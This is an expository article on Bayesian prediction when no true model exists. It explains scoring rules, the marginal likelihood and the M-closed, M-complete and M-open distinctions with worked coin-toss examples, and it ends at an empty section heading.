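# M-closed and M-open data: Bayesian prediction when no true model exists

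## How Bayesian prediction works and how predictions are scored

Bayesian statistics expresses beliefs about unknown quantities as probabilities and revises them by a fixed rule when data arrive. One of its main uses is prediction, in which a forecaster uses past observations to state probabilities for the next one. Textbooks usually start with a list of candidate models and assume that one of them generated the data, though few analysts believe this of their own models. José Bernardo and Adrian Smith's 1994 textbook *Bayesian Theory* calls the case where a model on the list is true M-closed (M stands for the list) and distinguishes it from the M-complete and M-open cases, where none is. Whether Bayesian prediction still makes sense in those two cases depends on what each part of the method does.

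### From a prior to a forecast

A model is a probability distribution for the data, or a family of such distributions indexed by one or more parameters. The usual model for a coin of unknown bias is a family with a single parameter, θ, the probability that each toss lands heads. Given θ, the tosses are independent.

The forecaster starts with a prior, a distribution of belief over the values of θ before the first toss. Under a uniform prior all values count alike: the belief that θ lies between 0.2 and 0.3 is one tenth, the same as for any other interval of that width. Now the coin lands heads seven times in ten tosses. The likelihood is the probability of exactly that sequence under each value of θ, which here is $\theta^7(1-\theta)^3$. It peaks at θ = 0.7, where it is about 0.0022, and at θ = 0.1 it is already below one in ten million. Bayes's rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood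 and divides by a constant that makes the result add up to one:

$$p(\theta \mid \text{data}) = \frac{p(\text{data} \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(\text{data})}$$

What comes out is the posterior, the forecaster's belief about θ after the tosses.

The divisor looks like bookkeeping, but a good deal of the argument over wrong models is about it. Statisticians call it the marginal likelihood, or the evidence, and it is the likelihood averaged over the prior:

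$$p(\text{data}) = \int_0^1 \theta^7(1-\theta)^3\,d\theta = \frac{7!\,3!}{11!} = \frac{1}{1320}$$

This is the probability that the model and prior together gave, before the first toss, to the sequence that then occurred. (A quick check: with a uniform prior every head count from 0 to 10 is equally likely, so seven heads has probability 1/11. Seven heads and three tails can come in 120 different orders, and 1/11 divided by 120 is 1/1320.)

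To forecast the eleventh toss, the forecaster averages the predictions of all the values of θ, weighting each by its posterior probability. The result is the posterior predictive distribution:

$$P(\text{heads} \mid \text{data}) = \int_0^1 \theta\,p(\theta \mid \text{data})\,d\theta = \frac{8}{12}$$

After $s$ heads in $n$ tosses, the same calculation gives $(s+1)/(n+2)$, which is known as Laplace's rule of succession. This is the frequency of heads after adding one head and one tail to the record. *Posterior Predictive for Bernoulli Trials with Beta Prior* (Lopes, 2026) derives the rule in two ways. Other priors give slightly different answers. For example, Lopes also works through a prior that slightly favours a fair coin. After three heads in ten tosses, it gives an average θ of 0.346, compared with 4/12, or 0.333, under the uniform prior.

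A non-Bayesian forecaster would more often predict with the single best-fitting value, 0.7. This is close to the Bayesian prediction of 8/12, but the two methods can give very different predictions early in a sequence.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecast of 8/12 does not turn out right or wrong when the coin lands heads, so judging it takes some other yardstick. A scoring rule is a function that turns a stated forecast and an outcome into a number. The one that matters most for Bayesian prediction is the log score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. With natural logs, a forecast of 8/12 for heads earns −0.41 if the coin lands heads and −1.10 if it lands tails. Higher is better, and a coin forecaster can earn at most zero, by giving probability one to the actual outcome. The log loss is the same quantity with its sign flipped. (The literature uses both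 orientations. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, think that penalties ought really to go by the name of loss functions, but regard the usage as past changing.)

Under this rule, the loss has no upper limit when a forecaster is confidently wrong. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* gives the example of someone who always uses the frequency seen so far as the forecast. If the first two coin tosses land tails, that person gives heads a probability of zero, and if the third toss lands heads, the loss is infinite. The posterior predictive probability of heads at that point is 1/4, which gives a loss of 1.39 for the same toss.

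A scoring rule should also give forecasters no reason to misreport their beliefs. Suppose a forecaster believes that the outcome follows a distribution Q and announces a distribution P. The rule is proper if, under Q, no announcement has a better expected score than Q itself, and strictly proper if every other announcement has a worse one. Some natural-looking rules are not proper, such as the linear score, an example Gneiting and Raftery (2005) give in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. The linear score is the stated probability of the actual outcome, without the logarithm, and higher is better. A forecaster who believes that heads has probability 2/3 and announces $p$ expects a score of $\tfrac{2}{3}p + \tfrac{1}{3}(1-p)$. This increases with $p$, so the forecaster does best by announcing $p = 1$ instead of 2/3.

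Under the log score, the same forecaster expects a score of $\tfrac{2}{3}\ln p + \tfrac{1}{3}\ln(1-p)$, which peaks at −0.637 when $p = 2/3$. Announcing 0.5 lowers the expected score to −0.693, and announcing 0.9 lowers it to −0.838.

The shortfall has a name, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_y q(y)\,\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is the expected log score lost by forecasting with P when outcomes follow Q. In the example, where the belief is 2/3, it is 0.057 for a forecast of 0.5 and 0.201 for a forecast of 0.9. It can never be negative, because $\ln x \le x - 1$ for any positive number $x$, with equality only at $x = 1$. Put $p(y)/q(y)$ for $x$ and average over Q: the left side becomes $-\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, and the right side is at most $1 - 1 = 0$. So for any belief about any set of outcomes, forecasting that belief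 gives a higher expected log score than any other forecast, which means the log score is strictly proper. KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense, because the order of its arguments matters. With a belief of 0.9 and a forecast of 2/3, it is 0.150 instead of 0.201.

Many scoring rules besides the log score are proper. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, penalises a forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). The log score is distinctive because it is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability the forecast gave to what actually occurred. *A survey of Bayesian predictive methods for model assessment, selection and comparison* (Vehtari and Ojanen, 2012) cites Bernardo's 1979 result that no other proper rule has this property, apart from rescaled versions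 of the log score.

If one of the forecasts is the true law, every proper scoring rule favours it in the long run. When all of them are wrong, the choice of rule can change which one comes out on top. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules will rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data. For example, if rain falls on one day in ten, one forecaster might always announce 1% and another always 25%. The first forecaster's expected Brier score is worse than the correct forecast's by 0.0081 and the second's by 0.0225, so the Brier score favours the first. The expected log score is worse by 0.144 for the first and 0.072 for the second, so the log score favours the second. A comparison of wrong models therefore has to specify the scoring rule.

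### The marginal likelihood as a running total

The log score has a close connection with the marginal likelihood. The chain rule of probability splits the probability of a whole sequence into the probability of the first outcome, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on. In logarithms the product becomes a sum:

$$\ln p(y_1,\dots,y_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

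Each term on the right is the log score of a posterior predictive forecast for one observation, based on the observations before it. So a model's log marginal likelihood is the total log score of a forecaster who uses that model from the start and updates after every outcome. Suppose the ten tosses came in the order below, with H for heads and T for tails.

| Toss | Outcome | Probability forecast for that outcome | Log score | Running total |
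|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H | 1/2 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 2 | H | 2/3 | −0.41 | −1.10 |
| 3 | T | 1/4 | −1.39 | −2.48 |
| 4 | H | 3/5 | −0.51 | −3.00 |
| 5 | H | 4/6 | −0.41 | −3.40 |
| 6 | H | 5/7 | −0.34 | −3.74 |
| 7 | T | 2/8 | −1.39 | −5.12 |
| 8 | H | 6/9 | −0.41 | −5.53 |
| 9 | T | 3/10 | −1.20 | −6.73 |
| 10 | H | 7/11 | −0.45 | −7.19 |

The ten probabilities multiply to 1/1320, whose natural log is −7.19. If the three tails had come first, the individual scores would have been different (the first head would have scored −1.61), but the total would still have been −7.19. Fong and Holmes (2019) note in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation* that the total is the same for any order of the data.

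The same tosses can be used to compare models. A model that fixes θ at one half gives any sequence of ten tosses the probability 1/1024, a log score of −6.93. This narrowly beats the uniform-prior model, even though seven heads in ten might look like a sign of bias. Fixing θ at 0.7 would have scored −6.11, but that value could only have been chosen after seeing the tosses. Analysts call the ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods, here about 1.29 in favour of the fair coin, a Bayes factor, and they use it to update the models' relative probabilities.

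Because the early forecasts depend almost entirely on the prior, the total score partly measures the prior. Fong and Holmes simulated 100 observations from a straight line plus noise and compared a constant, a straight line and a quadratic. With a moderate prior on the coefficients (variance 1), the straight line had the highest log marginal likelihood, −156.26 against −158.82 for the constant. When they widened the prior to a variance of 10,000, the straight line fell to −160.81 and the constant, whose own prior had not changed, won. When they started scoring only after each model had trained on at least a tenth of the data, the straight line won under every prior they tried. So a model can lose on marginal likelihood because its first few forecasts were very vague, even though its later ones are the best available.

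### Assumptions about the data

Forecasting from past observations requires an assumption about how they relate to future ones. Data are independent and identically distributed when every observation follows the same probability distribution and, once that distribution is known, no observation gives information about the others. Data are exchangeable for a given forecaster when reordering them would not change the probability the forecaster assigns to them. A stochastic process is a sequence (or larger collection) of uncertain quantities with a joint probability distribution, which can make today's value depend on yesterday's in any way.

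The coin forecaster's tosses are exchangeable but not independent. One head raises the forecast for the next toss from 1/2 to 2/3, although the first toss has no physical effect on the second. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, stress that the dependence reflects the forecaster's state of information. Their example is an urn of white and coloured balls in unknown proportions. The forecaster's probabilities are the same as if someone had drawn the proportions at random from a prior before drawing the balls, but the proportions were not actually chosen that way.

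This match is an instance of a theorem by Bruno de Finetti. For any infinite exchangeable sequence, the forecaster's probabilities are the same as if a law had been drawn from some prior and the observations then drawn independently from that law. Datta, Polson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?*, conclude that coherent prediction of exchangeable data is equivalent to Bayesian updating on an unknown law. Fortini and Petrone recall a similar theorem that doesn't require exchangeability, by which any complete set of rules for forecasting the next observation from the past ones determines exactly one stochastic process. Anyone who makes probability forecasts step by step has therefore specified a stochastic process, whatever the data source is like.

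None of this arithmetic required the coin to have a bias. The chain rule holds for any probabilities, and computing a log score takes only a stated probability and an outcome. The proof that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true beliefs averages over the forecaster's own belief Q, which may be badly mistaken. If the true law of the data replaces Q, the same proof shows that the forecaster who uses that law has the best expected score. Clarke and Yao (2023) argue similarly in *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction*, where they assume that the true density is a member of the model and show that the posterior predictive distribution is optimal in KL divergence. Fong and Holmes describe the marginal likelihood as the probability of generating the data under the prior if the model is correct, and as a predictive score if it is not. The formulas are identical under both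 readings, so the algebra alone cannot show where a true model has been assumed.

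## What M-closed, M-complete and M-open mean

An analyst who relies on a true model has to state that assumption separately from the formulas. Bernardo and Smith named three positions an analyst can take towards a list of models.

In the M-closed view, one of the listed models generated the data, but the analyst does not know which. In the M-complete view (Bernardo and Smith wrote "M-completed"), the analyst takes none of the listed models as true but has a fuller model, the belief model, which expresses their actual beliefs about future data. They keep using the listed models because these are easier to compute with or to explain. In the M-open view, none of the listed models is true and the analyst has no belief model, which *Discrimination for Two Way Models with Insurance Application* (2010) restates as having no overall statement of belief apart from the listed models.

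Key, Pericchi and Smith used the classification in a 1999 paper on choosing between models, and later authors often cite the two works together. *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (2013) cites the 1999 paper on the problems with using Bayes's rule when the form of the data's distribution is unknown, and equates that situation with the M-open case.

### What the belief model does

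Vehtari and Ojanen call a model a belief model when it is rich enough to capture the important uncertainties and has come through checks without serious faults. It stands in for the future. An analyst cannot score a forecast on observations that have not arrived, so they average its score over what the belief model $M_*$ predicts. With the log score, a listed model $M_k$ gets the expected score

$$\bar u(M_k)=\sum_{\tilde y} p(\tilde y\mid y,M_*)\,\ln p(\tilde y\mid y,M_k)$$

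where $y$ is the data so far and $\tilde y$ is the next observation. No listed model can beat $M_*$ by this standard, because the log score is strictly proper. A listed model falls short by the KL divergence between the two forecasts.

An M-open analyst has no $M_*$ to average over. Vehtari and Ojanen describe the usual substitute, which is to treat the observed data as a sample from the distribution that nobody can specify. Scoring a model on its training data would overstate its predictive accuracy, so leave-one-out cross-validation trains the model on all observations but one, scores its forecast for the one left out, and repeats this for each observation.

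We can apply all three procedures to the ten coin tosses from the previous section, seven of which were heads. Suppose the list has two models, a fair coin and a coin whose unknown bias has a uniform prior. The probability of heads on the next toss is 1/2 under the first model and 2/3 under the second.

An M-closed analyst who starts with equal probabilities for the two models ends with a probability of 0.56 that the coin is fair. This analyst's belief model averages the two forecasts using these weights and gives heads a probability of 0.573. An M-complete analyst might think that the tosser's technique changes over time and have an elaborate model of this that gives heads a probability of 0.62. An M-open analyst has no belief model, only the ten tosses.

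| View | What stands in for the next toss | Fair coin | Unknown bias | Belief model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-closed | average of the two models, heads 0.573 | −0.693 | −0.702 | −0.683 |
| M-complete | elaborate model, heads 0.62 | −0.693 | −0.669 | −0.664 |
| M-open | the ten tosses, each left out once | −0.693 | −0.706 | none |

On the same tosses, the M-complete analyst prefers the unknown-bias model and the M-open analyst prefers the fair coin, but neither result is secure. The M-complete ranking depends on how accurate the figure of 0.62 is, and Vehtari and Ojanen warn that mistaken beliefs about future data lead to poor estimates of a model's worth. The M-open ranking depends on a gap of 0.013 with a standard error of about 0.13, because ten tosses are a small sample for estimating how well a model will predict future data.

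### Belief models and true models

Vehtari and Ojanen distinguish a belief model from a true model, meaning the actual process that produces the data, because the two have different origins. An analyst arrives at a belief model by learning from data, and its probabilities combine any randomness in the target with the analyst's own ignorance. The target need not be random, since someone can have a well-developed belief model for the number of coins in a particular jar. A theorist, by contrast, postulates a true model in advance, usually with only general properties, such as that all observations come independently from one distribution.

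Vehtari and Ojanen find the postulate of a true model useful for theory because it lets a statistician ask how a method would perform on average over many data sets that the same law might have produced. They do not want practical methods to depend on it, because any calculation that requires the true model has to replace it with an estimate from the data or with the data themselves. The distinction between the true model and the belief model then becomes less clear.

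*Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) takes a more subjective position. It defines the "data generating process" as the beliefs the analyst would hold about the observations after unlimited reflection on all the available information. Unlimited reflection is impossible in practice, so any working model only approximates the analyst's beliefs, and the analyst is always in the M-open setting. A model can therefore be wrong without reference to any law of nature. Earlier subjectivists had similar ideas. Watson and Holmes (2014), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, quote de Finetti's admission that any opinion is "only vaguely acceptable", and his advice to check what happens when the starting opinion changes a little.

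### Different uses of "M-open"

Statisticians have since used "M-open" for several different situations. In the loosest use, it means only that the true model is not among those being compared. *Comments on Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection* uses the term this way, as does the abstract of *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017). This use doesn't distinguish M-complete from M-open problems, which matters little when the only question is whether a method needs the true model to be among the candidates.

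In their main text, Yao and colleagues define M-open more strictly. In their definition, a true model exists and is known not to be on the list, but the analyst cannot write down its predictions because the task is too difficult, the computation is intractable, or they lack the time or expertise. *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) gives nearly the same definition and describes the M-closed and M-complete cases as simplifications of reality.

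Yuling Yao is also an author of the review by Clarke and Yao, which gives two further definitions. In one passage, a problem is M-open if the analyst assumes no data generator at all and the idea of a best predictor makes no sense. A little later, M-complete and M-open problems differ mainly in whether the analyst has formulated an acceptable belief model. The two definitions are not equivalent, because a source might follow a definite law even though an analyst who has just encountered it has not formulated a belief model.

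Clarke and Yao also define M-complete differently. They use it for cases where an optimal predictor exists but can't be reached in practice, perhaps because the model behind it is too complex to conceive or would take an impractical amount of data to approximate. Their definition covers much of what Yao and colleagues call M-open.

Clarke and Chanda (2025), in *Online Prediction for Streaming Observational Data*, make the strongest assumption, that M-open data come from sources outside the class of stochastic processes. To explain what this excludes, they recall Kolmogorov's two conditions for a collection of probability assignments to define a stochastic process. The order in which the quantities are listed must not affect their joint probabilities, and summing the joint probabilities over all values of one quantity must give the joint probabilities of the rest. Someone who gives heads a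 probability of 0.5 on the first toss of a coin, but gives 0.3 to heads–heads and 0.3 to heads–tails, breaks the second condition, because the last two sum to 0.6.

These conditions apply to probability assignments. A string of outcomes contains none, so it can neither satisfy nor break the conditions, and observing a source never shows directly that it lies outside the class. Clarke and Chanda say that failing the conditions may not be enough to make a source M-open, and they adopt the exclusion as a working assumption. They give a more usable formulation in their abstract, that there may be no model that can be "safely and usefully assumed".

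M-open has two senses that need different treatment. Yao and colleagues use the weak sense, in which a true law may exist, but it is not on the list of models and nobody can write it down. Clarke and Chanda use the strong sense, in which no probability law for the source can usefully be assumed. An M-complete problem differs from both because the analyst can judge the listed models against something outside the list, either a belief model or an optimal predictor that the analyst takes to exist and can at least partly approximate.

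### Neighbouring ideas

Vehtari and Ojanen, following Sumio Watanabe's work on learning theory, explain that a true law is realizable when some parameter value in the model reproduces it exactly. If the model treats coin tosses as independent given an unknown bias θ, a coin with bias 0.6 is realizable, but a coin that repeats its previous result with probability 0.8 is not. The model's best approximation to the second coin is θ = 1/2, which still loses 0.193 in expected log score per toss against the true law.

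Realizability is a relation between a law and a model, and does not depend on what anyone believes. An M-closed analyst asserts that it holds. M-complete and weakly M-open problems are both unrealizable, and differ only in what the analyst has besides the list of models. In the strong sense of M-open there is no law, so the question of realizability does not arise.

People often reject the M-closed view by citing George Box's remark that all models are wrong but some are useful. Vehtari and Ojanen agree that, taken literally, the view fits only rare cases, such as a computer simulation that draws its data from one of the candidate models. They still think it is often reasonable to proceed as if the view held, because averaging over a list of models has predicted well in practice. Box's remark does not help to choose between the M-complete and M-open views. Clarke and Yao think that most people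 who gather data regard their problems as M-complete, and they find this compatible with Box's remark, "if uncomfortably".

A problem can be M-closed even if the analyst knows nothing about the parameters, such as a coin's bias. The list of models can also be infinite. Vehtari and Ojanen count a non-parametric model, which puts a prior over a whole space of functions, as M-closed. If the list contains the true distribution, more data will usually bring the analyst closer to it. More tosses of the self-repeating coin, by contrast, will pin down the best value of θ but will not reduce the loss of 0.193.

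Decision theory has its own version of the M-closed assumption, that the correct model is among those the decision maker considers. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020) traces this assumption to Abraham Wald's work of 1950 and drops it. The paper surrounds the listed models with "unstructured" ones, which have no scientific motivation of their own but represent ways the listed models might be wrong. It then ranks actions cautiously, taking these additional models into account.

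Watson and Holmes coined the term D-open for decisions made when the true model lies outside what the decision maker knows. They keep M-open for the problem of updating beliefs with a model known to be wrong. They separate the two because the harm done by a wrong model depends on its use. Suppose that data follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and a statistician fits a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. The chance of a value above 5 is about one in 150, but the normal model puts it at about one in 32,000. This error matters to an insurer who pays out above 5, but not to someone who needs only the mean. Watson and Holmes therefore worry only about errors in the unknowns that affect the loss, which Leonard Savage called the "small world" of the decision.

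A D-open decision can be safe in an M-open problem if the best action is the same under every plausible alternative to the model. An analyst therefore can't judge from M-openness alone how much is at stake.

### Four cases

A sample that looks normal gives an M-closed problem only if the analyst is prepared to assume that the normal model is true. Clarke and Chanda say that a data set that looks like draws from a normal distribution with known variance gives an M-closed problem, and that M-open data may show no clear pattern, not even a pattern of noise. The first claim is right for numbers that a computer has drawn from a normal distribution, but too generous for a hundred measurements of something in the world. A distribution with slightly fatter tails would usually produce a sample that looks just as normal, and Clarke and Yao stress how many models a goodness-of-fit test fails to reject.

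Protein synthesis is harder to classify. It depends on many biochemical inputs, catalysts and other conditions in the cell, and nobody can write down the full law. Clarke and Chanda call it very likely M-complete, because analysts may be convinced that a model exists and that they can approximate it in some circumstances. Under Yao and colleagues' definition, the same facts would make it M-open, since a true model exists but nobody can specify it. The disagreement goes away once we specify what the listed models are compared with. If a laboratory has a detailed simulation that it trusts, it can test a simple regression against the simulation, so its problem is M-complete. The problem is weakly M-open if the laboratory has only the regression and no idea how to approximate anything better.

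The third case is a contest that Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, described after a livestock show in Plymouth. Competitors paid sixpence each to guess what a fat ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed, and the best guesses won prizes. Galton discarded 13 defective or illegible cards and kept 787. He reported a median guess of 1,207 pounds against an actual weight of 1,198. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's working papers and found slips in both figures. The median was 1,208 pounds and the ox weighed 1,197, which was also exactly the mean of the guesses. (An exact hit is partly luck, and with one ox there is no telling how much.)

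Clarke and Yao use the contest as an example of an M-complete problem. They imagine that each man had his own model and prior in mind and announced the mean of his forecast. The analyst cannot see any of these, and so gives all 787 guesses equal weight. But the belief models belong to the competitors, some of whom were butchers and farmers who must have had definite views about how much meat there is on an ox. The analyst has no such model and cannot check the guesses until the ox is weighed. By the belief-model test, the analyst's problem is M-open in the weak sense.

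The guesses are a data source separate from the ox. Galton found that they did not fit a normal curve, with low guesses spread further from the middle than high ones. He suggested a wider normal curve for the lower half and a narrower one for the upper half, and wrote that he knew too little about how people judge weights to explain the anomaly. Wallis fitted a five-parameter distribution that allows for asymmetry and tails of different thickness, and it represents the main features of the guesses well.

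Streams of online sales are the standard example of strongly M-open data. Clarke and Chanda list real-time purchases along with sensor readings, financial data and weather data. They describe a source that runs endlessly and so fast that the forecaster must discard most of the data and announce each forecast before the next outcome. They count such streams as M-open because, they claim, nothing in them is stable enough for modelling to work. Speed and endless length would not be enough, since a computer could produce simulated coin tosses at the same rate. Modelling could fail, according to Clarke and Yao, if each observation follows its own law, unrelated to the others, because it is then unclear why one should help to predict the next.

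This is doubtful as a general description of online sales. Sales follow the day of the week, the season and the retailer's own promotions, and a retailer who has modelled these has a belief model of sorts. Clarke and Yao grant that some streams may be random, though too unstable for inference, and they call it an interesting debate whether automatically collected data of this kind are M-complete or M-open. Weather readings fit the list even less well, because a forecasting service has physical models of the atmosphere to compare them with, though they may look formless to a programmer who has just connected a sensor.

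### Whether M-openness belongs to the data or to the analyst

The weak sense explains the weather example, because the programmer and the forecasting service face the same source but only one of them has a belief model. Clarke and Yao accept this consequence, noting that one analyst may have formulated a belief model where another has not. The same difference can arise over time. Galton's 787 cards did not change between 1907 and 2014, but by 2014 Wallis had a family of distributions that Galton lacked.

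An analyst can take both positions in the same problem. Vehtari and Ojanen allow an M-closed or M-complete view of an outcome given its explanatory variables, together with an M-open view of the explanatory variables. For example, a shop might model sales given price and weather in detail but have no model of the weather, and reuse the weather from past days instead.

The M-closed label also depends partly on the analyst, who draws up the list of models. Adding the right model can make an M-open problem M-closed without changing the source. But the source determines whether an M-closed view is correct, so an analyst who takes that view because they wrongly believe the list contains the true model will still face the consequences of using a wrong model.

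The strong sense is harder to treat as relative, since it seems to concern the source itself. Clarke and Chanda write that two people may reasonably disagree about whether data are complex enough to be "genuinely" M-open, because the term is not precisely defined. Better definitions would not remove all of the disagreement. If a model kept forecasting a stream well, that would be good evidence that some law can usefully be assumed for it. The failure of every model tried so far is much weaker evidence that no law can usefully be assumed, as the next model might succeed. For example, the output of a pseudo-random number generator looks like coin tossing until someone learns the algorithm and its starting value, and can then predict every digit. The same asymmetry applies to the harder candidates for strong M-openness, such as literary texts.

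Clarke and Yao warn against misclassification in both directions. An analyst who treats an M-complete problem as M-closed will often get a biased predictor based on a wrong model, and one who treats an M-open problem as M-complete may be approximating a true model that does not exist. An analyst who assumes no law for a source that has one loses the accuracy that a good model would have added. The scoring is still valid in that case, because a log score does not require the outcomes to follow a law. Clarke and Chanda require the evaluation of an M-open predictor to be separate from its construction.

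## Why Bayesian prediction is justified when the true model is on the list

An analyst who takes the M-closed view can use several arguments for Bayesian prediction. Arguments that the forecasts will be accurate depend on the assumption that a model on the list is true, while arguments only that the forecaster's beliefs are consistent with one another need no assumption about where the data come from.

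### The forecast with the lowest expected loss

In 1975 the statistician John Aitchison proved that, if the model is true, no forecast has a lower expected loss than the posterior predictive distribution. Clarke and Yao give a short derivation. Suppose the true law is $p_\theta$ for some θ in the model. A forecaster who announces $q$ then loses $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\|q)$ compared with someone who knows θ. The forecaster does not know θ, and so averages this loss over the posterior, $w(\theta\mid\text{data})$. Write $m$ for the posterior predictive distribution. Because $\ln(p_\theta/q)=\ln(p_\theta/m)+\ln(m/q)$, and because averaging $p_\theta$ over the posterior gives $m$, the loss splits in two:

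$$\int \mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\|q)\,w(\theta\mid\text{data})\,d\theta=\int \mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\|m)\,w(\theta\mid\text{data})\,d\theta+\mathrm{KL}(m\|q)$$

The forecaster's choice of $q$ affects only the last term, which is zero when $q=m$ and positive otherwise. For the coin that landed heads seven times in ten, forecasting 8/12 has an average loss of 0.0397. This loss comes from not knowing the bias, and no forecast can avoid it. Forecasting the best-fitting value, 0.7, has an average loss of 0.0422.

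The argument assumes that the true law belongs to the model, that the posterior gives the right weights for the average, and that KL divergence is the right loss. One might object to the weights, since they depend on a prior that the forecaster chose. However, Hisataka Kuboki notes that Bayesian forecasting with a vague prior often has a lower expected KL loss than forecasting with the best-fitting value, whatever the true parameter value. In those cases, the Bayesian advantage does not depend on averaging the loss over θ.

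Suppose $n$ measurements come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and an unknown mean. The best-fitting forecast is a normal distribution centred on the sample mean, also with standard deviation 1, and its expected loss is $1/(2n)$. With a flat prior on the mean, the Bayesian forecast has the same centre but a variance of $1+1/n$, which allows for the error in the sample mean. Its expected loss is $\tfrac12\ln(1+1/n)$, which is always smaller. With 25 measurements, the losses are 0.0200 and 0.0196.

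Even in the M-closed case, the true model does not always predict best. Suppose the true mean is 0.1 and the forecaster has 25 measurements with variance 1. A model with an unknown mean contains the true law, and a rival model that fixes the mean at 0 does not. Always predicting 0 has a squared error of $0.1^2=0.01$, not counting the noise that affects every forecast. Predicting the sample mean has an expected squared error of $1/25=0.04$, because a sample of 25 typically misses the true mean by about 0.2. The false model also does better on the log score, where it loses 0.005 against the true law, compared with 0.0196 for the true model's Bayesian forecast. The two models predict about equally well at 100 measurements, and the true model predicts better with more.

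Clarke and Yao also point out that, for complicated sources, estimating a true but complex model can add so much variance that a simpler, slightly biased one predicts better. In an M-closed problem, they require only that the true predictor's prediction intervals be correct in the limit.

Aitchison's result still holds in this example because it concerns an average over the parameter values that the forecaster considers plausible. A flat prior treats a mean of 0.1 as no more likely than a mean of 50. A forecaster who had reason to expect a small mean, and used a normal prior centred on 0 with standard deviation 0.1, would have an expected squared error of 0.008, lower than either model above. But if the true mean were 1, the same prior would give an error of about 0.64, compared with 0.04 for the sample mean.

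### Learning the true law

Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that Bayesian forecasters whose list of models includes the true one will, according to their own prior, find it in the long run. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) sets out the conditions. The true θ is drawn from the forecaster's prior, the observations are drawn independently from $p_\theta$, and different values of θ give different laws. With probability one, the posterior then concentrates around the true θ. The forecaster's successive estimates form a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value always equals its current one, and Miller uses a standard theorem to show that they converge to what the forecaster would believe given an infinite record. Such a record would reveal the long-run frequency of every event, hence the law, and hence θ.

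The theorem's weak point is that "with probability one" refers to the forecaster's own prior. Someone who puts all their prior weight on a fair coin meets its conditions but will never learn that the coin has a bias of 0.6. Miller thinks this objection misses the point because a well-chosen prior does much better. If the model has finitely many parameters and the prior density is positive everywhere, the parameter values at which learning can fail have zero total volume. He concedes that the theorem does not settle whether any particular value is among them, and *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) treats this as the theorem's major drawback.

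When a model has infinitely many parameters, having the true law on the list does not guarantee that a Bayesian forecaster will find it. Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, recalls David Freedman's results from the 1960s on data that can take infinitely many values, such as counts with no upper limit. A forecaster who allows every possible law for the counts will, with most priors (in a topological sense of "most"), fail to find most of the laws, although with some well-behaved priors the forecaster would find any of them.

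Lorraine Schwartz's 1965 theorem uses a stronger condition, that the prior must give some weight to the distributions within any KL divergence of the truth, however small. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) suggests that Doob's conclusion may be enough for a Bayesian, but that a frequentist, who judges a method by how it performs under each possible true distribution, needs more.

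### Merging of opinions

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a related theorem in 1962 about two forecasters, Anna and Ben, who watch the same data. Suppose Ben gives positive probability to every event that Anna does, which means that Anna's distribution is absolutely continuous with respect to Ben's. Anna is then certain that their forecasts of the whole future will converge. If Anna's probabilities are the true law, Ben's forecasts approach the true probabilities.

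Ben meets the condition if his prior puts any positive weight on the true law, which is called a grain of truth. If that weight is one in a thousand, he gives every event at least a thousandth of its true probability.

Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, prove the theorem using bets. Suppose Anna is sure that a coin lands heads with probability 0.6 and Ben is sure that it is fair. On each toss, Ben pays Anna 9 for heads and Anna pays Ben 11 for tails. Anna expects to gain $0.6\times 9-0.4\times 11=1$ per toss, and Ben expects to gain $0.5\times 11-0.5\times 9=1$. By the law of large numbers, each is certain of winning 1 per toss on average in the long run. They cannot both win, so Anna is certain of something that Ben thinks impossible, and absolute continuity fails. Miller and Sanchirico show how to construct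 such bets from any persistent disagreement.

They conclude that the condition is much stronger than it looks. Ben's distribution rules out every long-run frequency except one half, even though treating all sequences of a given length as equally likely sounds as open-minded as possible.

The coin forecaster with a uniform prior also fails the condition. If the bias is 0.6, the true law gives probability one to a long-run frequency of exactly 0.6, but the forecaster gives it probability zero because a uniform prior gives no weight to any single value. The forecast for the next toss still approaches 0.6. *Compatible Measures and Merging* proves more generally that if the forecaster's prior is spread around the truth, forecasts of the near future come close to the true probabilities at almost all times, which is usually enough for prediction.

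Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, argue that rationality does not require absolute continuity. They also give an example in which one shared observation produces a sharp disagreement. Two people give an event G probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and both believe that a coin is fair and independent of G. They agree that the probability of a "match" is 0.5, where a match means that G occurs and the coin lands heads, or that G does not occur and it lands tails. After they both see the coin land heads, their probabilities for a match are 0.1 and 0.9.

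### Coherence and small worlds

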